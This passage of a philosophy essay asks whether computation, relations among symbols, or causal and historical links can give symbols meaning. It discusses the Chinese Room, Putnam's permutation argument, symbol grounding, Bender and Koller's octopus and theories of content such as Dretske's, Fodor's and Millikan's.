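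Always labelling the higher voltage 1 would settle this case, but not that of a gate with three voltage ranges, which Shagrir describes in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle otherwise. It computes AND if only the high range counts as 1, and OR if the middle range does too. Shagrir then alternates these gates with others that compute AND under either labelling, so that a chain of four computes AND every time under one labelling and AND, OR, AND, OR under the other. He argues that a machine built this way could run two different, equally complex programs at once with the same voltages, and still meet all of Chalmers's conditions.

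If running the right program is enough to have a mind, such a machine might have two. It might even run two copies of one mind in different states, so that one sees a red ball while the other sees a blue one. Chalmers accepts that a single lump of matter can have more than one mind. He says the same of the Chinese Room, where the man's brain has one causal organisation and the marks on paper have another. Shagrir thinks the extra minds make the view less plausible. They are strange, but they follow from Chalmers's view and don't make it inconsistent.

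The gate creates a more serious difficulty for the claim that computation fixes content. If we replace 7 with ○ and 4 with ●, its table matches the three-symbol system's, which fitted both rain and even numbers. So even after we decide which voltage to call 1, the gate's causal organisation doesn't settle whether 4 volts means rain, an even number or nothing.

Suppose Mira connects the gate to two rain sensors, which send 4 volts when wet and 7 when dry, and to a motor that closes her windows when the output is 4. We can say that the windows close if either sensor is wet, or that they stay open only if both are dry. The choice between OR and AND now makes no difference, because both descriptions state the same fact. The connection to the weather removed the difficulty, and that connection isn't part of what the gate computes. Searle was wrong to treat computation as something that exists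 only relative to an observer, but he can use this example to argue that even a real computation has no content of its own.

### Pipes, brains and chips

Some critics agreed with Searle about Schank's programs but thought neural networks were different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the Churchlands accepted that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blamed its method of computing. They held that the brain transforms vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the firing rates of a group of neurons, rather than applying rules to sentence-like symbols. Andy Clark, another philosopher, agreed that a program like Schank's knows nothing about restaurants. He thought brains owe their abilities to flexible, much finer-grained structures that such programs lack.

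Searle had already considered a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. According to the brain simulator reply, a computer running this program would understand Chinese because it would process information exactly as the speaker does. In response, Searle replaced the rule book with a huge set of water pipes, arranged like the speaker's neurons, and had the man open and close valves as the program directed. He found it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese.

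The absence of understanding is less obvious with the water pipes than in the original story. The man's ignorance is weak evidence, because he only turns taps for the system that produces the answers. That leaves the intuition that plumbing can't understand, which resembles Leibniz's thought about the mill, but the chemicals that pass between neurons look no more promising than water. The gym full of people doing a network's calculations has the same weakness, and so does Block's earlier story, in which the whole population of China telephones one another in the pattern of a brain's activity. Block used it mainly to ask whether a nation could be in pain when none of its citizens was.

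Pylyshyn objected to Searle with a different case, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. The person would go on talking as before, but if Searle is right, at some point the words would stop meaning anything to the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a version in which Searle, sitting in the Chinese Room, controls the artificial neurons of a patient called Otto by radio. Nobody else would notice any difference, which leaves the question of whether Otto would and, if so, when.

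Otto can't tell anyone that he has noticed, because the signals to his mouth are the same as ever. Chalmers argues that it is implausible for one system to have a basic mental property and another to lack it if such small steps can turn the first into the second. This is good evidence against the idea that only living cells could support meaning, but it isn't proof, because Otto's understanding might fade gradually while his speech stayed the same, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time. The case is also weaker evidence that programs can support meaning than that chips can, because Otto keeps his eyes, his hands and a lifetime of eating hamburgers, none of which a program in a closed room has.

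### Doing a network's sums by hand

Language models work on vectors, as the Churchlands wanted, but the man in the room could still run one by hand. For example, the people outside could number all the Chinese characters, give him the instructions for an unrealistically small network, and pass him a slip with the number 4.

1. He looks up 4 in a table and copies out its list of numbers, which is (2, 1).
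2. He subtracts the second number from the first and gets 1, then the first from the second and gets −1. The instructions tell him to replace any negative result with 0, so his new list is (1, 0).
3. To score character 7, he multiplies this list by the weights 3 and 1 and adds the results: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3. For character 12 the weights are −1 and 2, so the score is −1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = −1.
4. He raises 2.718 to the power of each score, which gives about 20.09 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, he gets probabilities of about 98.2% for character 7 and 1.8% for character 12.

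He hands back a 7. To readers of Chinese, character 7 may mean "raining" and character 12 "purple", but he has only looked up, multiplied, added and divided numbers. A real model is so much bigger that he would need far longer than a lifetime to produce a sentence, but the steps would still be arithmetic of this sort.

He could also train the network. Suppose a second slip tells him that the next character was 7. He multiplies the shortfall in its probability, 0.018, by a step size of 0.5 and by the 1 in his list, then adds the result to the first weight for character 7, which rises from 3 to 3.009. The same rule lowers the first weight for character 12 from −1 to −1.009. After enough slips, the network's predictions would improve and it would follow rules that nobody had written, but the man still wouldn't know any Chinese.

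Vectors and learning therefore make no difference to Searle's argument about the man in the room, which has the same strength and limits for a neural network as it had for Schank's scripts.

### Is the room out of date?

Chang-Eop Kim's 2026 paper *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* argues that the Chinese Room is an "implementation-dependent" thought experiment, meaning it persuades us only if we picture a certain kind of machine. Kim finds two assumptions in this picture. The first is that a designer writes the rules in advance and that the symbols have no relations except those the rules state, so "mountain" and "river" are two unconnected shapes. The second is that the system has no access to what it is doing and can't tell a question about feelings from one about geography.

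Kim argues that today's networks violate both assumptions. They learn their rules, their activations place related things near one another, and their reports about themselves sometimes depend on their internal states. Kim doesn't conclude that the networks understand, and grants that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. Kim proposes splitting understanding into three dimensions: how well a system captures the structure of the world, how much access it has to its own states, and whether it has experiences. The Chinese Room scores high on experience and close to zero on the other two. Language models score well on structure, have a little access to their own states, and may or may not have experiences.

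Searle doesn't need the first assumption, since the man can do a network's sums, including its training, without learning Chinese. Likewise, if a model's self-report that it is "thinking about ships" depends on certain numbers inside it, the man can calculate those numbers and copy out the report without knowing that it mentions ships. Kim never considers this case.

The scores for the room also combine the man's experience with the rule book's supposed lack of structure. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. To produce such answers, the rule book would almost certainly have to connect "mountain" with "river" in many ways, though an extremely long list of ready-made answers could perhaps avoid this. So the room's rules may capture as much structure as a language model does.

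Kim is more persuasive about why so many people feel sure that nothing else in the room understands. They imagine a clerk leafing through a phrase book, which is easier to dismiss than a system whose internal states are arranged in much the same way as the things people talk about. Searle's story never justified their confidence, and a more accurate picture of the machine should weaken it further.

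## Can relations among symbols settle what they refer to?

The three-symbol system could be about even numbers or about rain, but it had only four rules. A language has tens of thousands of words, and each connects with many others. Rain falls from clouds, makes streets wet and leads people to carry umbrellas, none of which is true of even numbers. Perhaps only one interpretation fits a network of that size. If so, a system that had mastered it would not need senses or anything else for its symbols to be about things.

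### Meaning as a place in a network

According to conceptual-role semantics, a symbol's meaning is the part it plays in a system of thought: what a thinker infers from it, what she infers it from, and which other symbols it goes with. Mira's inferences with "and" were a small example. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, borrow a larger one from Block. The equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people who use it can say little about what force ultimately is, yet their thoughts about force don't seem meaningless.

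William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, used a similar idea against Searle. Semantics is usually a relation between symbols and things outside the system. Rapaport pointed out that a mind also has to represent those things, so a word and the concept it expresses are both inside the mind. The link between them is then a relation among internal symbols, which he counted as syntax. He called this view "syntactic semantics" and concluded that the right kind of syntax is enough for understanding. But if Mira understands "car" by linking it to an inner concept, we still need to know what makes that concept about cars.

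Piantadosi and Hill apply conceptual-role semantics to language models. They deny that a word's meaning is whatever it refers to. We understand "justice" although it has no obvious referent, "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists, and "perpetual motion machine" although none could exist. Their best example is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody who knows the word has thought of every possible stamp. Someone who knows it knows roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards came in, she could tell at once that people might buy stamps with them, because she connects "stamp" with "payment".

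These examples show that knowing what a word means isn't the same as knowing which things it refers to, but they don't show that relations among words can supply reference. The description of a stamp picks out stamps only if "pay", "letter" and "deliver" already refer to something, and we understand "aphid-sized accordion" because we know what aphids and accordions are. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters only for some words. Their further claim that the right relationships among concepts allow a person to determine what a word refers to is in dispute.

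Piantadosi and Hill argue more convincingly that a model can learn the relationships among concepts from text. People's concepts influence what they write, so the text carries traces of how those concepts are related. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often places parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although nobody showed it one. We can't tell what a model has learned just from knowing that it was trained to predict words, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

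The comparison with the moon also shows what might be missing. Suppose someone received the moon's positions as a column of numbers, with no hint of where they came from. She might find the right equation without knowing that it described the moon.

Some theories of this kind go beyond relations among symbols. The role of "This is a cat" might include saying it when one sees a cat and shutting the bird's cage when one hears it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, which explains meaning by rules of inference, has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. That seems right, but a theory that includes such interaction no longer explains reference by relations among symbols alone.

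### Giving every name a new referent

The stamp example works one word at a time. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) describes a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" by saying that Jack the Ripper did a list of things. If exactly one person did those things, the name refers to him. The detective can also introduce two names at once, for instance by supposing that Jack the Ripper worked with Jill the Slasher and saying what each did. In both cases he relies on words that already refer to things.

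The philosopher David Lewis then asks what would happen if someone introduced the entire vocabulary in this way. With no older words, every word would refer to whatever made the whole body of theory true. Lewis calls this global descriptivism. On this view, relations among words in effect settle what they refer to. Putnam's permutation argument shows what is wrong with this view.

Suppose a world contains just three objects: Mira, her yellow car and an oak tree. A small language has the names "Mira", "Wagon" and "Oak", the predicate "is yellow" and the verb "sees". Only the car is yellow. Mira sees only the car, and nothing else sees anything. We can now shift every referent one place, from Mira to the car, from the car to the tree, and from the tree to Mira.

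| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Mira" | Mira | the car |
| "Wagon" | the car | the tree |
| "Oak" | the tree | Mira |
| "is yellow" | true of the car only | true of the tree only |
| "sees" | holds from Mira to the car only | holds from the car to the tree only |

"Wagon is yellow" was true because "Wagon" referred to the car and "is yellow" applied to it. The sentence is still true, because "Wagon" now refers to the tree and "is yellow" now applies to that. "Mira sees Wagon" also remains true, and "Oak is yellow" remains false. Every sentence has kept its truth value even though every name now refers to something else.

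The same holds for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each object to an object and never sends two to the same one. If a name used to refer to *x*, it now refers to π(*x*). If a predicate *F* used to apply to the objects in a set *S*, it now applies to the objects that π sends the members of *S* to. Then

"*n* is *F*" is true on the new interpretation if and only if π(*x*) is in π(*S*), which is true if and only if *x* is in *S*.

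The last clause is the sentence's truth condition on the old interpretation. Verbs such as "sees" work the same way with pairs of objects. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so it can't change either. "Something is yellow" stays true because π reaches every object, and whatever made it true before has a counterpart that makes it true now. Every valid inference also stays valid.

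In the shifted language, "sees" refers to a different relation, which holds between two things when the objects that π sends to them stand in the relation of seeing. The fact that cars can't see is therefore no objection to the shift. Adding the sentence "Cars can't see" to the language doesn't rule out the shift either, because the shift gives that sentence's words new referents too and leaves it true. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam extended the argument to what would have been true in other circumstances. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries in some possible situations, including the actual one, while the sentence stays true in exactly the same situations as before.

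This matters for language models because the shift doesn't change any text. A model trained on everything written in the usual language would receive the same text if the writers had been using the shifted one. Whatever the model learned about which words go together would be equally correct in both cases.

Nobody concludes from this that "cat" refers to cherries. As PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains, Putnam didn't accept that reference is so indeterminate. He considered that result absurd and used it to argue against metaphysical realism, which implies that even an ideal theory of the world might be false. Lewis keeps realism and rejects global descriptivism instead. On both views, something besides the relations among words has to settle what the words refer to.

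### Do irregular structures help?

A large network of words is very irregular. "Rain" has connections that no other word has, so it may seem that only one thing in the world could match its position in the network. The three-object world shows when this reasoning works.

Suppose that "is yellow" and "sees" already have their usual meanings and only the names need referents. The three names can be assigned to the three objects, one each, in six ways. Only the usual assignment preserves every sentence's truth value, because Mira is the only one who sees anything, the car is the only yellow thing, and the tree neither sees nor is yellow. If the language lacked the verb "sees", "Mira" and "Oak" could trade referents, because no sentence in it would distinguish the two objects. The structure's irregularity therefore helps determine what the names refer to. But if "is yellow" and "sees" also need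 interpretations, each of the six assignments can preserve every truth value under some interpretation of those predicates, even though the structure is just as irregular.

People who imagine matching a network of words to the world usually assume an interpretation of some relations. They assume that "near" means near, or that similarity between words represents similarity between things. Experimenters who compare a model's arrangement of colour words with how people see colours also begin by choosing which relation to compare. Their results can be informative, but the relations inside the model do not determine that choice.

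The mathematician Max Newman saw a more general version of the problem decades before Putnam. Russell claimed in 1927 that we know only the structure of unperceived parts of nature, not their intrinsic character. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about them.

Two systems have the same structure, in Newman's sense, if we can pair off their members so that a relation holds between two members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation holds between their partners in the second. For example, we could draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The dots and lines would have the same structure as the group, though being joined by a line is nothing like knowing someone.

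Newman then pointed out that any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, as long as we may choose the relation. A spoon, a cloud and the number seven can have the structure of the three-object world if we choose a property that belongs only to the cloud and a relation that holds only from the spoon to the cloud. Saying that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure therefore tells us almost nothing. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, the consequence is that observation could reveal only how many things there are.

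Newman showed that Russell's defender can't solve the problem by allowing only "real" relations and excluding those we define simply by listing pairs. Suppose four events have the names *a*, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that links the first to each of the others and links no other pair. "Having names from different alphabets" does this, and it isn't just a list. We can't dismiss this relation as unimportant, because we can't compare relations for importance if all we know about them is which things they hold between. Newman concluded that Russell needed at least one relation that we know directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time.

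Newman's argument shows the limits of the purely structural knowledge that Chalmers attributes to his pure thinker. If the thinker understands *cause*, it can say that the world has a certain *causal* structure, which is far from trivial. But it must already have that concept, and a network in which "cause" is just another symbol doesn't supply it.

### Does the world have natural joints?

One reply to Putnam's problem is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam answered that this theory of reference is just more theory. Its words, including "cause", also need interpreting, and the permutation can reinterpret them along with the rest of the language.

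Lewis's reply seems decisive. The proposal is that cats must really cause people to say "cat". It isn't enough for an interpretation to make the sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" come true, which is easy. Someone who has to justify every word she uses can never win an argument with a sceptic about reference, but her account of how words refer may still be true.

Lewis himself looked for the missing constraint in the things words refer to, rather than in causes. Some classes of things are natural, in that their members really are alike. Others are arbitrary. The coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe together make up an object of a sort, but a poor candidate for a word to refer to. Naturalness comes in degrees. The silver things form a better class than the metal things, and the green things form a worse one than either. The "grue" things are worse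 still. ("Grue" is a word philosophers invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise.)

On this view, the best interpretation balances making what people say true against giving their words natural referents. Physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Cats are less natural, but we could define them from these basic properties through a long chain of definitions. An arbitrary class would need a far longer chain. The shifted meaning of "sees" does badly by this standard, because the simplest way to define it is to start with seeing and add the permutation.

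Lewis's constraint doesn't require any causal connection between a symbol and its referent. If he is right, a network of words in a system without senses could refer to cats because cats are the most natural things that fit it, even if the system had never encountered one. But relations among symbols would not settle reference by themselves, since reference would also depend on which classes in the world are natural.

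Naturalness also leaves some questions of reference unsettled. Rainy stretches and even numbers are both fairly natural classes, so it gives us little reason to prefer either interpretation of the three-symbol system. It may exclude cherries as referents of "cat", but it can't connect anyone's words to one particular cat. Similarly, Mira's car and its perfect duplicate on a distant planet are equally natural, so something else has to determine which of them she is thinking about. Lewis accepts some indeterminacy, and admits that undetached parts of rabbits may be only slightly less eligible referents than rabbits. He also allows descriptions to mention causes and the speaker's own situation.

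### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, just as people have deciphered ancient scripts. But a learner with no first language would go from one string of meaningless symbols to another forever. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Leibniz's account of blind thinking faced the same regress, which arises even if no one chooses strange referents for the symbols.

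The learner wouldn't need help with every word. Consider a dictionary with six entries.

| Word | Words its definition relies on |
|---|---|
| rain | water, sky |
| water | rain |
| sky | cloud |
| cloud | sky |
| umbrella | rain |
| storm | rain, sky |

Someone who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the definitions alone, because "rain" and "water" depend on each other, as do "sky" and "cloud". If she learns "rain" and "sky" in some other way, she can get "water", "cloud", "umbrella" and "storm" from the definitions. She needs to start with either word from each pair, so the smallest sufficient sets have two words, and there are four of them.

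Harnad and several colleagues did the same with real dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016). They first repeatedly removed words that no remaining definition used, which left about a tenth of each dictionary. The smallest sets of words from which a reader could learn every other word from definitions alone held about 1% of the dictionary, and each dictionary had a huge number of these sets. The calculation assumes that anyone who knows all the words in a definition can learn the word it defines. That assumption is generous, since it can be hard to recognise a bird, for example, from its dictionary entry.

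The 1% result shows how far relations among words can extend reference once some words already refer. Like the detective with his older words, a reader who knows the starting words can go on to learn a whole language. But the reader still needs some starting words, and a bigger dictionary wouldn't remove that need.

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, but holds that it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, the ability to connect words with things by sensing and acting on them. He offers some "hunches" about why it does so well without this, and suggests that language at the scale of a large model's training text contains benign biases that guide the model towards sensible output. So Harnad can accept that a model has learned an enormous amount from relations among words and still deny that it understands them. He presents this as a dialogue with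 GPT-4, which describes his position back to him and agrees with it. As with ChatGPT's answers about the Chinese Room, its agreement isn't evidence for either side.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and they also recognise conventional meaning, which an expression keeps across all its uses. They claim that a system trained only on form, such as marks on a page, can't learn either kind of meaning.

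Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus does well at small talk. When A describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that sort of thing. A finds the reply meaningful, but according to Bender and Koller she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what she means and can't help. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get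 away with this!"

The story combines the claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from several objects in front of it with the claim that its ignorance would eventually show in what it writes. The second claim has become less plausible, since current language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model learns from a vast number of descriptions of animals, tools and emergencies. Whether an answer is useful depends largely on how things relate to one another, and text contains plenty of information about that.

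The first claim doesn't depend on how well the octopus performs, because an octopus given only words has no way to match them to the objects in front of it. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, but they compare the octopus with people who don't know that water is H₂O and so couldn't identify it by its chemistry. Those people lack one part of the concept of water but have many others. Similarly, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like but knows that they grow on trees and that people eat them.

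The comparison understates the difference between the octopus and people who had never heard of H₂O. Those people could still drink water and point to it, so their other beliefs were clearly about water. The octopus's other beliefs consist only of more words, and the permutation argument applies to the whole set. But Bender and Koller define meaning as involving a connection to something outside language. Someone who thinks that knowing how words relate is already part of knowing what they mean has no reason to change her mind because of the story. It shows that the octopus lacks something important, but not that it has learned nothing about meaning.

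On another reply, the octopus can refer to coconuts without ever having encountered one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's argument that language models may inherit reference from the community whose writing they learn from, much as Chalmers's pure thinker/talker could think of Barack Obama through other people's words.

If this reply works, the octopus refers to coconuts because of the history of its words, and two systems with identical networks of symbols can have different histories. A printed calendar also gets its words from English speakers, so anyone defending the reply has to explain what else a system needs for a word to count as its own. According to the same survey, about half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 questionnaire agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in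 some non-trivial sense.

### What can a perfect learner get from assertions?

Bender and Koller's second example was a model trained only on Java code. They argued that the model couldn't learn what the programs do, because the code doesn't include their output. But programmers often write tests into their code, and they usually expect those tests to pass. For example, the line "assert x == 3" checks that *x* equals 3. A model trained on many such lines might learn what the rest of the code does.

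Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much could be learned this way. They replaced the text with a better source, an "oracle" that truthfully answers any question of the form "Do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" A learning program can ask the oracle a finite number of questions and must then produce a representation of each expression. A second program receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide whether the expressions have the same value there. It can't consult the oracle, and it must never be wrong. If both programs succeed for every language in a class, Merrill and colleagues say the class can be emulated.

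Merrill and colleagues' first theorem is about languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, which they call strongly transparent. They prove that a learner can emulate the whole class. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression, and stops at the first that does. It then represents the expression by that string's place in the order. For example, "2+2" and "1+3" both get the number that belongs to "4". The search always ends because the expression itself is one of the strings.

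We can apply this method to the three-symbol system, which is strongly transparent. The learner would give ○ \* ● \* ○ the same number as ● and sort every string correctly into one of two groups. It still couldn't tell whether the second group stood for rain or for even numbers. So even the positive theorem is about recovering which expressions are equivalent, not what they refer to.

The second theorem concerns languages in which context matters. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages based on the programming language Python. Each language has a hidden number *m*, which may be infinite, and each program in it tests whether some finite number *n* is less than *m*. The learner has to represent the test and the word "True" well enough to show when they have the same value.

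Suppose the learner asks about several values of *n*, the largest of which is 100, and the oracle answers each time that the test equals "True". The hidden number *m* could be infinite or it could be 101. The learner gets the same answers in both cases, so it produces the same representations. But when *n* is 200, the test is true if *m* is infinite and false if *m* is 101. The second program has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. More questions wouldn't help, because after any finite number of them, *m* could still be just above the largest *n* the learner has tried.

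The proof is correct, but it relies on strong assumptions. The learner doesn't know *m* in advance, programs can contain arbitrarily large numbers, and a single mistake counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* had a maximum, a learner could find *m* quickly by repeatedly halving the range. With a maximum of a million, about 20 questions would be enough. They also say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, though they expect them to be harder.

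The theorem also doesn't isolate what is wrong with learning from text, because the limit it describes applies to learners who can see as well. A finite number of yes-or-no answers can't identify one of infinitely many possibilities with certainty. Someone who could run any finite number of these programs, and see whether each printed "True" or "False", would therefore have the same trouble as the learner.

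Later work examined entailment, the relation between two sentences when the second must be true if the first is. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved in 2022 that entailments can be recovered from the probabilities in an ideal language model, meaning one that has learned the probabilities of texts perfectly. Their proof assumes that the writers of those texts are truthful, informative and concise. A concise writer who has just written "It is pouring" has little reason to add "It is raining", so if the second sentence rarely follows the first, that is a clue that the first entails it.

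Merrill and other colleagues tested this on real models in 2024. They could detect entailment better than chance, but only by reversing the test, because entailed sentences tended to be *more* likely than the theory implied. Real writers, however, repeat themselves, explain and sum up. So text contains evidence about entailment, but how to read it depends on why people write what they do.

### Inference, similarity and reference

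Relations among symbols can supply much of what people ordinarily count as meaning. The pattern of inference for a word such as "and" may be its whole meaning. Putnam's argument even depends on keeping the interpretation of such words fixed, and Lewis complains that Putnam never says why they should be exempt from reinterpretation. Relations can also capture similarity, such as "glow" being closer in meaning to "shine" than to "blaze". They supply most of what a person needs to know about the meaning of "postage stamp", provided that "pay" and "letter" already refer to something.

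The relations among symbols limit what a word like "coconut" could refer to, but they do not single out one referent. The permutation preserves every inference, entailment and judgement of which words are alike, so a system could not rule out the shifted referents by getting better at any of these. A system can therefore know that coconuts are hard, edible and bigger than walnuts, in whatever sense inference and similarity allow, without this settling whether its symbols are about coconuts.

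That doesn't show that language models fail to refer. Their symbols have causes and a history, and any of the remedies for Putnam's problem might apply to them. A small stock of words that already refer can support a whole vocabulary, so a model might need only a few connections of the right kind with the world.

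## Can sensors, causes or training history give symbols content?

A computer with a camera and an arm has connections with hamburgers that a dictionary lacks, and according to the robot reply to the Chinese Room, Searle's man lacks them too. Proponents of the reply suggest putting the computer in a body with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, and letting it learn about hamburgers as a child does, by seeing and handling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett, Harnad and the philosophers Margaret Boden and Jerry Fodor among those who have given versions of the reply.

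### The man in the robot's head

Searle had already answered the robot reply in his 1980 article. He first noted that its defenders give up the claim he was attacking, that running a program is enough for understanding, because they add causal connections to the program. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach the man now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands out work the robot's motors, but he doesn't know this. Suppose the camera points at a hamburger and a slip marked 0417 drops into the room. Following the rule book, he hands back 88, and the robot's arm reaches out. The man has helped the robot get food without knowing that any food was there, because in Searle's view the camera only gives him more symbols to process.

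As in the original room, the man's ignorance doesn't settle what the whole system understands. He does the job of the robot's brain. As Boden points out, a brain doesn't see bean sprouts or understand English, although the person whose brain it is may do both.

Fodor made a different objection in a reply published with Searle's article. He agreed that running a program isn't enough for understanding. But he argued that Searle had tried only one kind of causal link between symbols and things, one that passes through a man sitting in a robot's head, and that it may be the wrong kind. Seeing also requires the right kind of link. A neighbour might watch the street and press a button that gave Mira a visual experience of a car whenever one passed. Passing cars would then cause her experiences, but few people would say that she saw them.

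Searle replied that no causal link would by itself enable the man to interpret a symbol as meaning egg foo yung. The man would have to know about the link, and that knowledge would already have content, so the explanation would be circular. This is true of the man, but Mira doesn't interpret her own belief that it is raining. If every state with content needed an interpreter, the interpreter's states would need another one. A causal theory therefore doesn't need to include an interpreter, but it does have to explain which causal links give symbols content. Fodor left that open in his reply.

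### A cow in the dark

The simplest causal theory is that a symbol is about whatever sets it off. Suppose a "horse" symbol occurs in Mira's mind when she sees a horse. One night she mistakes a cow in a dark field for a horse, and the cow sets off the symbol too. But on this theory, the symbol is about both horses and cows in the dark, so she has made no mistake, and nobody could ever be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the symbol would mean "horse *or* cow in the dark".

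Dretske's solution, from 1981, relies on information and learning. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is a horse only if

P(it is a horse | the signal occurs, given the background conditions) = 1.

If two in every hundred occurrences of Mira's symbol come from cows, the probability that a horse is present when the symbol occurs is 0.98, and the symbol doesn't carry the information that there is a horse. But it may have carried that information while she was learning. Her teachers showed her horses in good light and corrected her errors until the symbol occurred only when there was a horse. According to Dretske, the symbol then acquired the content *horse*, and it keeps that content when a cow later triggers it.

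Fodor objected that Mira would have produced the same symbol during her lessons if someone had shown her a cow in the dark, and it was only luck that nobody did. So even during the lessons, her symbol reliably went with the category "horse or cow in the dark". Dretske could say that her teachers meant to teach her about horses, but he would then be using their intentionality to explain hers. It is also hard to say when the lessons ended.

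Fodor's own theory doesn't rely on lessons. He noticed that cows set off the symbol only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, say because Mira began to use it for teapots, cows in the dark would stop too. But if she carried a torch, cows would no longer set it off and horses still would. On Fodor's account, a symbol means *horse* if horses set it off, anything else that sets it off does so only because horses do, and horses would still set it off if the other causes didn't. He called this relation asymmetric dependence.

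But horses set off the symbol by looking like horses. If horse-like appearances stopped setting it off, horses in plain view would stop too, whereas if horses changed their looks, the old appearances would still set it off. By Fodor's test, the symbol seems to be about appearances. Fodor replied that the link between horses and the symbol doesn't depend on any one appearance, since Mira can also tell that there is a horse from a whinny, a hoofprint or a groom's remark. This reply helps with people, but much less with a simple device that has one sensor. Fodor's theory also doesn't explain why cows set off the symbol only because horses do. The obvious explanation is that Mira takes the cow *for a horse*, but that assumes the content the theory is meant to explain.

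The philosopher Ruth Millikan starts from biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Symbols can have functions in the same sense. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her view with a monkey's call. One monkey produces the call and another, the consumer, responds to it. The consumer's behaviour determines the call's content. If monkeys climb trees when they hear a certain call, and climbing helped their ancestors because leopards were nearby, the call means that there is a leopard.

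This account can explain error because a thing can fail to do what it is for, even most of the time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that a creature watching for predators is better off with many false alarms, because missing one predator could be fatal. Functions can come from learning as well as evolution. Mira's "horse" symbol leads her to fetch a saddle, and she kept using it because there was usually a horse to saddle. Applying the symbol to the cow is a mistake because saddling the cow won't work.

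But the history may fit several contents. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which kept their ancestors alive because those things were flies and flies are food. So the frog's state might mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*. Millikan's emphasis on the consumer favours *food*, though frogs can't detect nourishment at a distance. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That seems fair for frogs, but it would be less satisfying to hear that it doesn't matter whether Mira's thought is about horses or horse-like appearances.

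### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that the copy doesn't really recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and means nothing by its words.

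Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On Millikan's theory, his states therefore have no functions and so no content, and he also lacks the learning that Dretske's theory requires for content. Many philosophers find this result absurd. If Swampman jumps aside when a yellow car comes towards him, some state of his seems to have represented the car accurately. Fodor's theory avoids the result, because horses would cause Swampman's symbols in the same way as they would cause Davidson's.

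Whether content requires a history seems to depend on the content. A swamp copy of Mira would say that she wanted to drive her car home, but nothing connects her with the car in Mira's street rather than its perfect duplicate on a distant planet, so history does seem necessary here. It seems much less necessary for a state that represents something yellow coming nearer. Defenders of Millikan can dismiss our intuitions about freak lightning, since the theory is meant to explain real animals, but they have to accept that the copy would gain content over the following weeks without behaving any differently.

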